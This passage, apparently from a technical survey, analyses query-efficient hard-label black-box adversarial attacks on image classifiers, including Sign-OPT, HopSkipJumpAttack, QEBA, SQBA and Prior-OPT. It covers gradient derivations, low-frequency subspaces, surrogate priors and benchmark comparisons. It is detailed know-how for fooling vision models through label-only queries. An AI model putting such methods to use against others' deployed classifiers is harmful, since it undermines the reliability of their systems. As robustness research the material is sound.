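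The paper found the two attacks "remarkably similar" in query efficiency, because two hundred random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, each constraint would fix one component of z separately. The shortest solution would set that component to sᵢ, so z would be the plain signed sum that Sign-OPT uses. But in targeted attacks on a vision transformer, Ma and colleagues measured mean distances of 8.3 for Sign-OPT and 10.3 for SVM-OPT after 20,000 queries.

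### The gradient of g is part of the boundary normal

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* places OPT and Sign-OPT in a separate line of work that "bypasses explicit normal estimation". Ma and colleagues similarly divide attacks into boundary search and ray search. A short derivation shows that the two gradients are closely related, even though the algorithms look different.

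Write H(θ, λ) for the margin function at distance λ along the ray, so H(θ, λ) = S(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖). By the definition of g, H(θ, g(θ)) = 0 for every direction near the current one. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

∇_θ H + (∂H/∂λ)·∇g = 0, so ∇g = −∇_θ H / (∂H/∂λ).

Ma and colleagues prove this formula and use it to compute the gradient of g on a surrogate model. The formula requires S to be smooth, the original image to be correctly classified, and the slope of S along the ray to be nonzero where the ray crosses the boundary.

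The chain rule then brings in the normal. Let θ have length 1, let n be the boundary normal at the crossing point, and let ω be the angle between them. Moving outward along the ray changes S at the rate ‖∇S‖ cos ω. Turning the ray moves its end sideways only, by g times the size of the turn, so it picks up only the part of ∇S perpendicular to the ray. Substituting both and cancelling ‖∇S‖ gives

∇g(θ) = −(g / cos ω) · (n − cos ω · θ).

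The last bracket is the part of the boundary normal perpendicular to the ray, so the gradient of g is a negative multiple of it. In the two-dimensional example, the formula gives (0, −6.67), close to the measured slope of −6.55.

The vector in brackets has length sin ω, so the gradient has length g·tan ω. The gradient is zero when the ray meets the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues prove that their iteration, given exact gradients, converges to a point where the ray also meets the boundary at a right angle.

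### How similar are the probes?

The probes are also nearly the same. If u has length 1, Sign-OPT's query lands almost exactly at

x + δ·(u − (u·θ)θ), with δ = g(θ)·ε,

where x is the current boundary point. This is HopSkipJumpAttack's probe x + δu with its component along the ray removed. In high dimensions that component is tiny, but it can still change the label, because a probe's movement towards the boundary is just as small. For a flat boundary, the two attacks get different answers for the same u with probability (90° − ω)/180°. The angle ω depends on how far the attack still has to go, since cos ω is the shortest possible distance divided by the current one:

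| Current distance ÷ shortest distance | Angle ω | Probes with different answers | sin ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76° | 8% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 60° | 17% | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 25° | 36% | 0.42 |
| 1.01 | 8° | 46% | 0.14 |

The last column shows how the difference affects accuracy. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the whole normal, but its binary search back towards the original image undoes any movement along the ray. Only the perpendicular part of the estimate helps, and its cosine with the right direction is smaller by a factor of sin ω. Sign-OPT's probes measure only the perpendicular part, so they avoid this loss. The two estimators are practically interchangeable far from the minimum, but Sign-OPT's estimator should be better close to it.

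This advantage has a limit because Sign-OPT's probes lie on a sphere around the original image, and the sphere curves away from a flat boundary towards the side where the attack fails. Once tan ω falls to about ε√d/2, most of the answers are "rose" and carry little information. With ε = 0.005 and directions of length 1, this happens when ω falls to about 8 degrees on a CIFAR-10 image and 44 degrees on a 224 by 224 image. Large images therefore need a smaller ε, which requires a more precise value of g.

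### What still differs

The remaining differences lie mostly in what each attack does with its estimate:

| | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per estimate | 100√t in round t | 200 |
| Correction for uneven labels | subtracts the mean label | none |
| Scaling for l2 attacks | rescales the estimate to length 1 | plain average, with the step size set by line search |
| Step size | starts at the current distance divided by √t, then halves until the attack succeeds | searches for the step that gives the smallest g |
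| Role of binary search | returns the point to the boundary | gives the distance to compare the next probes with |

HopSkipJumpAttack accepts any step after which the attack still succeeds, even if the next boundary point is further from the original input. A line search on g can reject such a step with only one query at the old distance.

Function values can also be used to estimate the gradient's length, which signs alone can't provide. Xu and colleagues first combine the signs into a single direction, then measure the slope of g along it with a finite difference. This adds only one binary search to the 200 sign queries. The slope is easier to measure than one in a random direction because the combined direction lies much closer to the gradient.

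In direct comparisons, HopSkipJumpAttack tends to start faster and Sign-OPT to finish slightly better. *Sign-OPT* reports this pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues found it in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer for ImageNet, where they measured these mean l2 distances:

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 2,000 | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
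| 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

*Sign-OPT* attributes the pattern to variance, arguing that HopSkipJumpAttack evaluates one point per direction while Sign-OPT compares two. This is doubtful, because each HopSkipJumpAttack label is also a comparison, between S at the queried point and its known value of 0 at the current point. Both attacks get one bit per direction from one query.

The sin ω factor and Sign-OPT's stricter step rule could each explain part of its late lead. The estimators are nearly equivalent early on, so Sign-OPT's slow start must have another cause. Sign-OPT begins by testing 100 random directions and then uses 200 probes in its first estimate, compared with 100 for HopSkipJumpAttack, so Sign-OPT has taken fewer steps by 1,000 queries. Neither comparison varies these choices one at a time, so the results can't show which matters most.

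## Sampling probes from fewer dimensions

In both HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT, a 224 by 224 colour image needs 49 times as many probes as a CIFAR-10 image for an equally accurate estimate. An attacker can use fewer probes by drawing their directions from a subspace with m dimensions instead of d, usually one made up of smooth patterns. For example, if the attacker draws a random 56 by 56 colour image and enlarges it to 224 by 224, the result always lies in a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full 150,528.

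### The break-even condition

Let ρ be the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, divided by the length of the whole gradient. Then ρ² is the share of the squared gradient that lies inside the subspace. Every probe direction is perpendicular to the part outside, so at a flat boundary that part has no effect on the labels. The attack works as if the image had only m values and the gradient were its own projection. For q up to m perpendicular directions, this gives

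E[γ²] = ρ² · (1/m) · (2(q−1)/π + 1).

The factor ρ² is there because even a perfect estimate of the projection has a cosine of only ρ with the true gradient. Dividing by the full-space formula leaves ρ²·d/m, so the subspace improves the estimate if

ρ² > m/d.

Considering a single probe gives the same condition. A typical probe moves δρ/√m along the normal if it comes from the subspace and δ/√d if it comes from the full space. These distances are equal when ρ² = m/d.

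For the 56 by 56 subspace, the threshold is 1/16. With 100 probes per estimate:

| Share of squared gradient inside (ρ²) | Typical cosine | Full-space probes needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.014 | 48 |
| 0.0625 | 0.021 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 1,600 |

A random subspace contains, on average, a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared norm, so sampling probes from it neither helps nor hurts. Any gain must come from knowing something about where gradients tend to lie.

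A good subspace also eases the two problems that limit the probe radius. At ρ = 0.5, the probes move twice as far along the normal, so the leftover distance from the boundary can be twice as large. In the curvature bound of Chen and colleagues, m replaces d and the projected gradient replaces the full gradient, so the radius can be ρd/m = 8 times as large.

### QEBA's three subspaces

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, keep the HopSkipJumpAttack loop and change only where the probe directions come from. They test three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions:

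- QEBA-S enlarges small random images by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. It relies on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients.
- QEBA-F uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. It draws random weights for the slowest waves, the low frequencies, and sets the rest to zero.
- QEBA-I computes gradients on five surrogate models for 280,000 images and finds their principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation among them. The surrogates serve only to choose the subspace.

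For a very small radius, the paper's theorem gives an expected cosine of c·ρ·√(q/m), where c is a constant between 2/π and 1. This agrees with the formula above, where c is about 0.80 in high dimensions. The paper reports ρ = 0.5 at m = d/16. Because ρ is a ratio of lengths, the subspace contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length. The paper gives the resulting cosine as about 0.06 for 100 probes, but its own formula gives 0.04, and even c = 1 would give only 0.052. The correct improvement over the full space is therefore twofold, not threefold.

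QEBA also keeps the full-space probe radius, D/d, so it doesn't use the extra room that the subspace provides.

The success rates below are for targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18, with 50 image pairs. The thresholds are mean squared errors (the squared l2 distance divided by d) of 0.001 and 0.0001, or l2 distances of 12.3 and 3.9.

| l2 threshold | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
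|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 12.3 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 12.3 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 3.9 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 3.9 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

To reach a similar success rate, HopSkipJumpAttack needs roughly twice as many queries as the attack that samples probes from fewer dimensions. That difference is smaller than the fourfold reduction per estimate expected when ρ = 0.5. The query count for a whole attack need not fall by the same factor as the count for one estimate, and ρ may also change as the attack proceeds.

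Each image pair accounts for two percentage points, so most of the differences among the three subspaces mean little. Li, Xu and colleagues suspect that QEBA-I does no better than the others because 280,000 images are too few to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions.

### Smoothness fails at edges

Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of an object's edge can have different gradients. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* checked this on 50 ImageNet images and found that the more two neighbouring pixels differed in value, the less often their gradients had the same sign. An enlarged or low-frequency probe smooths across such edges, so it misses some of the gradient there.

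The paper's remedy is to pass each random direction through a joint bilateral filter, with the original image as a guide. The filter replaces each value by a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights

exp(−distance²/2σ_s²) · exp(−(difference in the guide image)²/2σ_r²).

The first factor gives more weight to nearby pixels, and the second to pixels of similar brightness. The probe is therefore smooth within an object but can change abruptly at its outline. Each image gets its own family of directions, and choosing it takes no queries.

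### Learned projections

Fixed families of waves or enlarged images do not depend on the classifier. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) train a neural network f to produce probe directions that look like gradients. They train three kinds of generative network on gradient images computed from five surrogate models: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN). During the attack, f turns a short random vector v into a full-size direction f(v), and the attack averages these directions with their labels as before.

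The theory offers only limited support for this. In the general bound, curvature in f adds error and lowers the guaranteed cosine. A second theorem shows that some nonlinear projection has a better guarantee than a given linear one, but the proof constructs that nonlinear projection from the margin function S, which the attacker can't see. The paper describes an efficient search for such a projection, with guarantees, as an open problem.

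The theorems also describe a slightly different attack. They analyse small steps in the network's input, f(x₀ + δu), while the actual attack scales the network's output and submits x + δf(v). Each label in the actual attack belongs to exactly the direction that enters the average, so curvature in f doesn't cause the error that the bound allows for. The quality of the gradient estimate depends instead on how well the network's output directions cover the gradient.

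The experiments used a ResNet-18 on four datasets, with 50 image pairs each. All the projections except the GAN consistently beat HopSkipJumpAttack. Higher cosines went with smaller distances. The cosines were low on ImageNet, where the plotted scale runs only to about 0.03, compared with about 0.2 on CelebA, a dataset of faces. The GAN did best on CelebA, where gradients have a simpler pattern. It reached a mean squared error of 0.0001 in a few hundred queries, while the other projections took more than a thousand and HopSkipJumpAttack more than ten thousand. On datasets with more complex gradients, it stopped improving early, at a poor solution. Li, Li and colleagues suspect that unstable GAN training is the cause. A generator that produces too narrow a range of directions would have the same effect.

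### How many dimensions to keep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, search for the number of dimensions to sample from. Their attack, PSBA, trains a GAN on gradient images at 7 by 7 pixels, then at 14 by 14, and so on up to 224 by 224. At each scale it attacks ten validation pairs for ten steps, with 100 probes per step, and compares the average distance with that at the previous scale, stopping when the distance increases.

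They frame the choice as a trade-off between a small m and a large ρ. Doubling the side of the small image quadruples m, so it improves a single estimate only if ρ² also rises about fourfold. If higher frequencies carry less of the gradient, this never happens while m is well above the number of probes, and a very small subspace gives the most accurate estimate. The main reason to keep more dimensions is then that the attack can eventually reach a smaller distance. A scale chosen after 1,000 queries may therefore be too small for an attack with 20,000.

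The search selected a scale of 28 by 28 for 24 of the 36 combinations of nine models and four datasets. On ImageNet, it selected 56 by 56 for eight of the nine models. Zhang and colleagues first enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224, and CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to the same size. For these datasets, a scale of 28 by 28 therefore removes mostly dimensions that the enlargement added. On CIFAR-10 at its original size, it would keep 2,352 of 3,072 dimensions.

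The same paper also isolates the effect of frequency by taking the output of the 224 by 224 generator, which performs poorly, and removing everything above a chosen frequency. This improved the attack considerably, and an intermediate cutoff worked best. Since the generator stayed the same, the improvement must come from removing the high frequencies.

PSBA's lead over other attacks is largest at small budgets. Against the CelebA ResNet-18, for example, the success rates at a mean squared error of 0.0001 were:

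| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | PSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 48% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 92% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 98% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 100% | 96% |

From 3,000 queries on, QEBA-S and PSBA differ by only one or two images. Some success rates in the published tables fall as the budget rises. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack drops from 40% at 3,000 queries to 22% at 5,000, which can't happen in a single set of runs if the attack keeps its best result. The large differences at 1,000 queries are probably real, but small differences between budgets are unreliable.

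### The floor on the distance

A subspace can speed up an attack early on and still prevent it from finding the closest adversarial example. Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest successful change has length h. If the projection of the unit normal onto the subspace has length ρ, a successful change confined to the subspace must have length at least h/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the attack can't get below twice the shortest distance, or four times the smallest mean squared error. The 56 by 56 subspace breaks even at ρ = 0.25, where it gives the same accuracy per probe as the full space, but the attack can't get below four times the shortest distance however long it runs.

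QEBA isn't completely confined to the subspace. Each of its steps lies in the subspace, but the starting image usually doesn't, and binary search only shrinks the starting image's contribution. The part of the change outside the subspace is therefore always a scaled copy of what it was at the start. That part lowers the floor only if it happens to point along the normal.

GeoDA, the attack of Rahmati and colleagues, is confined for l2 distances, because each new point lies in the direction of the estimated normal from the original image. Its low-frequency version draws Gaussian probes whose covariance matrix Σ includes only m low-frequency DCT patterns. The expected estimate Σn is then proportional to the projection of the normal n, and no number of probes can recover the rest. The paper reports no cosines for this version, but it does report median distances for 350 ImageNet images on a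 ResNet-50:

| Queries | l2, full space | l2, subspace | l-infinity, full space | l-infinity, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

In l2, the subspace reduces the distance by 31% at 1,000 queries but by only 5% at 20,000. A floor would produce this pattern, but both versions could also be approaching the same minimum. In l-infinity, the advantage doesn't shrink, possibly because GeoDA keeps only the sign of each entry for l-infinity attacks. Taking signs turns a smooth pattern into one with sharp edges, so the perturbation is no longer in the subspace and the floor doesn't apply.

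An attacker could avoid the floor by switching to full-space probes once progress in the subspace stops. Drawing a new random subspace for each estimate would also avoid it, but would not improve accuracy.

### Gradient frequencies in robust models

Low-frequency sampling works only if the attacked model's gradient is mostly low-frequency, and this depends on both the dataset and the training. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) provides the most direct measurements. It averages the DCT of the gradients that PGD, a standard white-box attack, follows on normally and adversarially trained models:

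| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | towards high frequencies | shifted to low frequencies |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet | low to middle frequencies | concentrated further |

The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that gradients of a normally trained CIFAR-10 model were mostly low-frequency. Enlarging the images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 probably explains the difference. The highest frequency a 32 by 32 image can hold is only a seventh of the highest a 224 by 224 image can hold, so a frequency that is high at the original size becomes low after enlargement. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 model that takes images at their original size, a low-frequency subspace could fall below break-even and make the attack worse.

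Other work supports the shift towards low frequencies under adversarial training. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that attacks on robust models rely mainly on low frequencies, while attacks on normal models use both high and low ones. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), adversarially trained CIFAR models lost almost no accuracy when high frequencies were removed from their inputs, though high frequencies still helped a little on Tiny ImageNet. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial changes to a robust model's inputs have similar frequency content to natural images, and suggested that the model's gradients may be biased towards low frequencies.

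A low-frequency attack should therefore gain more from its subspace on an adversarially trained model than on a normal one, especially on CIFAR-10. Attacks that differ only in their subspace could then rank differently on the two models. The spectra don't show how large the effect is, because none of these measurements gives ρ² for a particular subspace at the boundary points that a label-only attack visits.

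An evaluator who has the model can measure this without using any of the query budget, by computing the true gradient of S at boundary points from early and late in an attack and projecting it onto the subspace. Comparing ρ² with m/d shows whether the subspace helps each estimate, and 1/ρ gives the approximate floor on the distance.

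## Adding guesses from surrogate models and past queries

Sampling from a subspace relies on a general assumption about gradients, such as that they are smooth. An attacker can also start from a specific guess, called a prior, about the gradient at the current point. This prior usually comes from a surrogate model. Networks trained on the same task often share weaknesses, so an adversarial example made for one often fools another, and their gradients tend to point partly in the same direction.

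Even a rough guess at the gradient, called a prior, is valuable because each probe adds so little accuracy in high dimensions. Let α be the cosine between the prior and the true gradient. A prior with α = 0.3 is as accurate as an estimate from about 430 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, or about 21,000 probes on a 224 by 224 image. Computing the prior takes no queries to the target model. However, the attacker can't observe α, and so doesn't know how far to trust the prior.

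### How much weight a guess deserves

Suppose the attacker has two perpendicular directions of length 1. One is the prior p, with cosine α. The other is an estimate v from 200 probes, with a cosine of 0.20, as on a CIFAR-10 image. The combination a·p + b·v then has the cosine

(a·α + b·0.20) / √(a² + b²).

This is largest when a and b are in the ratio α to 0.20, and its largest value is √(α² + 0.20²).

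| Prior's cosine α | Prior alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Equal weights work well when the prior is about as accurate as the probes. Compared with using the probes alone, they reduce the cosine by 30% if the prior is useless and by 65% if it points slightly the wrong way. The best ratio of prior weight to probe weight also depends on the image size. For α = 0.3, it is 1.5 to 1 on a CIFAR-10 image but about 10 to 1 on a 224 by 224 image, where 200 probes give a cosine of only 0.029.

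### Weights chosen in advance

Biased Boundary Attack, from *Guessing Smart* (2018), keeps the loop of Boundary Attack but mixes the surrogate's gradient into each random sideways step. Ma and colleagues give 0.3 as the recommended share for the surrogate. A share of 1 would make the sideways step a PGD step. If the surrogate's gradient and the random direction are perpendicular unit vectors, mixing them with weights 0.3 and 0.7 keeps about 39% of the surrogate's cosine with the true gradient. A surrogate cosine of α = 0.3 would then fall to 0.12, while a purely random step on a 224 by 224 image typically has a cosine of 0.0026.

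*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes two further ways to bias the attack's steps. The attack can draw them from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and it can multiply them by a mask that moves some pixels more than others. Perlin noise is a low-frequency prior, like the subspaces in the previous section. *Guessing Smart* tested Perlin noise on Tiny ImageNet with an attack that only guesses directions at random, using 1,000 queries per image. Switching from Gaussian to Perlin noise reduced the distance by 63%.

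The surrogate's share stays at 0.3 however well the surrogate performs. When Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer (ViT) using another transformer, ConViT, as the surrogate, Biased Boundary Attack reached a mean l2 distance of 22.7 after 1,000 queries, compared with 37.8 for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 10,000 queries it did worse than HopSkipJumpAttack, with a distance of 8.6 compared with 5.6. The fixed share may be part of the reason, but the attack also discards every failed step, as Boundary Attack does.

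In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) switch between the surrogate's gradient and the query-based estimate instead of mixing them. Their attack, SQBA, follows the surrogate's gradient alone until its line search finds only a small step. It then switches entirely to HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate, with about a tenth as many probes per round. A useless surrogate does limited damage because the attack soon drops it. But SQBA never combines the two directions, which would raise the cosine from 0.30 to 0.36 in the table above.

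SQBA also selects where to compute the surrogate's gradient. Park and colleagues examined the gradient along the line from the original image to an adversarial example for the surrogate. It points almost along this line near the original, but is nearly perpendicular to it from about a fifth of the way onwards. As in HopSkipJumpAttack, only the perpendicular part of the gradient helps. SQBA therefore collects gradients from the later part of the line, tests them on the target model, and keeps the one that gives the closest adversarial point.

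An attack counted as successful if the l2 norm of the change was at most a tenth of the image's. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, SQBA with a MobileNet surrogate succeeded on 38% after 100 queries and 82% after 1,000. The best of the other attacks reached 8.5% and 60.5%. At 100 queries, the comparison is mostly between starting points. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100 queries for its first estimate alone, so it hasn't yet taken a step, while SQBA starts from a point found using the surrogate's gradient.

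According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA) also starts by using the surrogate to produce an intermediate adversarial example. It then refines this example with random samples shaped by how sensitive the noise is in different places, and adjusts its step size and the spread of the samples based on earlier queries. Ma and colleagues criticise CISA, SQBA and Biased Boundary Attack for setting the prior's coefficient empirically, with no way to correct it when the surrogate is wrong.

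### Past queries

An attacker without a surrogate still has the answers to all earlier queries. Adaptive History-driven Attack (AHA) uses these answers to choose where to sample next in a random walk along the boundary, much as Brendel and colleagues had suggested for Boundary Attack.

*Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* found that adding the last few gradient estimates to the current one made the attack worse. Reusing estimates is like having more probes if the gradient changes little from one round to the next. But on 50 ImageNet images, gradients in successive rounds of HopSkipJumpAttack were not very similar during the first 50 rounds, though they became more similar later. So the paper's first version included only past estimates from nearby points. On MNIST, this still reduced the distance more slowly than using no history.

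The paper's explanation is that the attack has already moved as far as it could in the old direction. In line search, the slope along the line is zero at the best point. An old estimate can therefore resemble the current gradient and still be a poor direction for the next step. If the last step went too far, the best correction is to move back.

The final version of the attack, DBA-GP, therefore subtracts the past:

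new direction = 2·(current estimate) − (average of similar past estimates),

with both terms rescaled to length 1. The average includes only estimates from the last five rounds that came from nearby points and have a cosine above 0.1 with the current one. If there are none, the direction stays as it is. The subtraction turns the estimate away from the old direction by at most 30 degrees.

This rule probably depends on the edge-preserving filter that DBA-GP applies to its probes. If two independent estimates of the same gradient each have cosine γ with it, their expected cosine with each other is γ². For 100 unfiltered probes on a 224 by 224 image, γ² is about 0.0004, so the cosine between estimates would almost never reach a threshold of 0.1. Filtered probes vary in far fewer dimensions, so their estimates can be much more similar.

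In the MNIST ablation, the filter and the subtraction each helped, and using both worked best. On ImageNet the paper tested only the complete attack, in targeted attacks on 50 image pairs. After 5,000 queries against a ResNet-50, these were the mean squared errors, with success rates at a threshold of 0.001:

| Attack | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.0081 | 6% |
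| AHA | 0.0067 | 32% |
| QEBA | 0.0064 | 36% |
| DBA-GP | 0.0025 | 48% |

DBA-GP clearly leads in distance, but it is unknown how much of that lead comes from past queries. AHA, which relies on past queries without DBA-GP's filter, did about as well as QEBA, which uses only a subspace.

### Measuring the weight

All these methods use a guess in a way that is fixed in advance. An attacker can instead test the guess on the target model. A finite difference, as in OPT, gives the slope of g in the guessed direction, and this slope is the weight the guess should get.

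Ma and colleagues build two attacks on this idea, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT. Both extend Sign-OPT, and both accept s priors from s surrogate models. One round works as follows:

1. Follow the current ray θ on each surrogate and find the surrogate's own boundary by binary search. This uses no queries to the target.
2. Hold that distance fixed and compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to θ. At the surrogate's boundary, this gradient is proportional to the gradient of its ray distance. At any other distance it generally isn't.
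3. Draw q − s random directions. Make all q directions perpendicular to one another and of length 1, starting with the priors. A second prior thus keeps only what the first one lacks.
4. Query the target once per random direction and add up the signed directions, as in Sign-OPT.
5. Weight the priors. Prior-Sign-OPT queries each prior once and gives it a weight of +1 or −1, like any random direction. Prior-OPT rescales the sum from step 4 to length 1, measures the slope of g along this sum and along each prior by binary search, and uses these slopes as weights.
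6. Choose a step size by line search and turn the ray.

Prior-OPT still uses only the sign of the slope along random directions, which takes few queries to find, because these directions all have similar, tiny cosines with the gradient. The priors' cosines may differ greatly from one another, so the slopes along the priors are worth measuring. Xu and colleagues later added surrogate priors to a faster ray search, PARS-OPT.

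Targeted attacks need an extra rule, because a ray that reaches the target class on the attacked model may never reach it on the surrogate. In that case, the attacker replaces the target class with the class the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the attacked model's boundary, at a distance of g(θ) + 1. If the surrogate predicts the correct class there, the attacker uses the first wrong class along the ray instead. The prior can therefore be a gradient towards a class other than the target, which probably makes it less accurate.

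### What the theorems predict

Ma and colleagues derive the expected accuracy of both estimators. Let α₁, …, α_s be the cosines of the priors after step 3, and let A be the sum of their squares. Theorem 3.3 gives the mean cosine for Prior-Sign-OPT:

E[γ] = (1/√q) · [|α₁| + … + |α_s| + (q−s)·√(1−A)·b],

where b is the average absolute cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in d − s dimensions, about √(2/(π(d−s))). The derivation is the same as for Sign-OPT. The factor √(1−A) is there because the random directions can capture only the part of the gradient that the priors miss.

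Theorem 3.4 gives the mean squared cosine for Prior-OPT:

E[γ²] = A + (1−A) · (1/(d−s)) · (2(q−s−1)/π + 1).

Here the squares add. The first term comes from the priors, and the second is Sign-OPT's accuracy on the rest of the gradient.

With 200 directions, one of them a prior, the formulas give these typical cosines:

| Prior's cosine α | CIFAR-10, Prior-Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10, Prior-OPT | 224 by 224, Prior-Sign-OPT | 224 by 224, Prior-OPT |
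|---|---|---|---|---|
| no prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.049 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.066 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.076 | 0.90 |

On CIFAR-10, a prior with α = 0.3 raises the cosine from 0.20 to 0.36 for Prior-OPT but barely changes it for Prior-Sign-OPT. Once α passes about 0.61, Prior-Sign-OPT does worse with the prior than without it.

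A better prior makes the estimate worse because a sign gives every direction the same weight. At α = 0.3, the prior should get about 21 times the weight of a typical random direction. Instead, it is one of 200 equally weighted unit vectors in a sum of length √200, or 14.1, so it can never add more than 1/14.1, or 0.07, to the cosine. The better the prior is, the less of the gradient the other 199 directions can recover. A perfect prior would have a cosine of 1 on its own, but the other 199 directions would all be perpendicular to the gradient, and adding them would lower the cosine to 0.07.

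This problem can't occur in the ImageNet experiments below, which use q = 200 directions. Comparing the two formulas at α = 1 shows that a single good prior can hurt Prior-Sign-OPT only if q is larger than about √(πd/2), which is about 70 on CIFAR-10 and 490 on a 224 by 224 image. On large images, the random directions capture so little of the gradient that even an underweighted prior improves the estimate.

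The theorem's condition for Prior-OPT is easy to meet. One prior improves the estimate if α is above roughly √(2/(πd)), which is 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on a 224 by 224 image. This threshold is the average absolute cosine of a random direction, so a prior only has to be better than the random direction it replaces.

### Results on undefended models

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images per model and measured the mean l2 distance, with 200 directions per estimate. The surrogates below are ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ConViT. These are the mean distances in untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries:

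| Attacked model | Sign-OPT, no prior | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | Prior-OPT, ConViT | Prior-OPT, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 5.56 | 4.90 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 6.07 | 4.45 | 3.70 |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.75 | 3.61 |

All three attacked models are transformers, and the transformer surrogate helped far more than the convolutional one. On Swin Transformer, the distance was 9.63 with the ResNet-50 prior alone, 5.56 with ConViT alone, and 4.90 with both, so most of the improvement came from having a better surrogate rather than from having two. With five surrogates, four of them transformers, the distance fell to 2.58. When the attacked model was a ResNet-101, the ResNet-50 prior alone reduced the distance from 4.75 to 2.16.

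Similar architecture is only part of the explanation. In a test on CLIP, an image classifier trained on pairs of images and text, a single ResNet-50 prior reduced the distance from 35.7 to 18.2, even though CLIP's image network was a transformer and was trained quite differently. Five surrogates reduced it to 5.7.

These gains require more computing time. Running 10,000 queries for one image against a ResNet-101 took 112 seconds with Sign-OPT and 342 seconds with Prior-OPT on the same graphics processor. Prior-OPT also requires a surrogate model, which gives it information that Sign-OPT doesn't have.

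A surrogate can improve the starting direction as well as the estimates. On ResNet-101, starting Prior-OPT from a PGD attack on the surrogate reduced the distance at 1,000 queries from 18.4 to 4.9. By 10,000 queries, the distances were nearly equal, at 2.16 and 2.11.

### Why a prior can make the attack worse

The ViT result seems to contradict Theorem 3.4. A ResNet-50 gradient almost certainly has a cosine above 0.002 with the true gradient, at least early on, yet the attack ended at 5.20 with it and 4.57 without it. The distances at smaller budgets show that the prior did help at first:

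| Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 42.8 |
| 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 8,000 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

One reason is that the theorem counts directions instead of queries. Prior-OPT uses q − s + (s+1)k queries per estimate, where k is the number of queries in one binary search, which Ma and colleagues put in the tens. At k = 15, an estimate with one prior takes 229 queries instead of 200, and 30 of the 229 are for binary searches. Spending those 30 queries on random directions would also improve the estimate, so using the prior is better only if its cosine with the true gradient is at least 0.011 on a 224 by 224 image, or 0.08 on CIFAR-10.

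Prior-OPT's extra queries could explain most of the gap on ViT if the prior contributes almost nothing late in the attack. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT has made about as many estimates as Sign-OPT has after 8,700. Interpolating between Sign-OPT's results at 8,000 and 10,000 queries gives a distance of about 5.15 at 8,700, close to Prior-OPT's 5.20 at 10,000.

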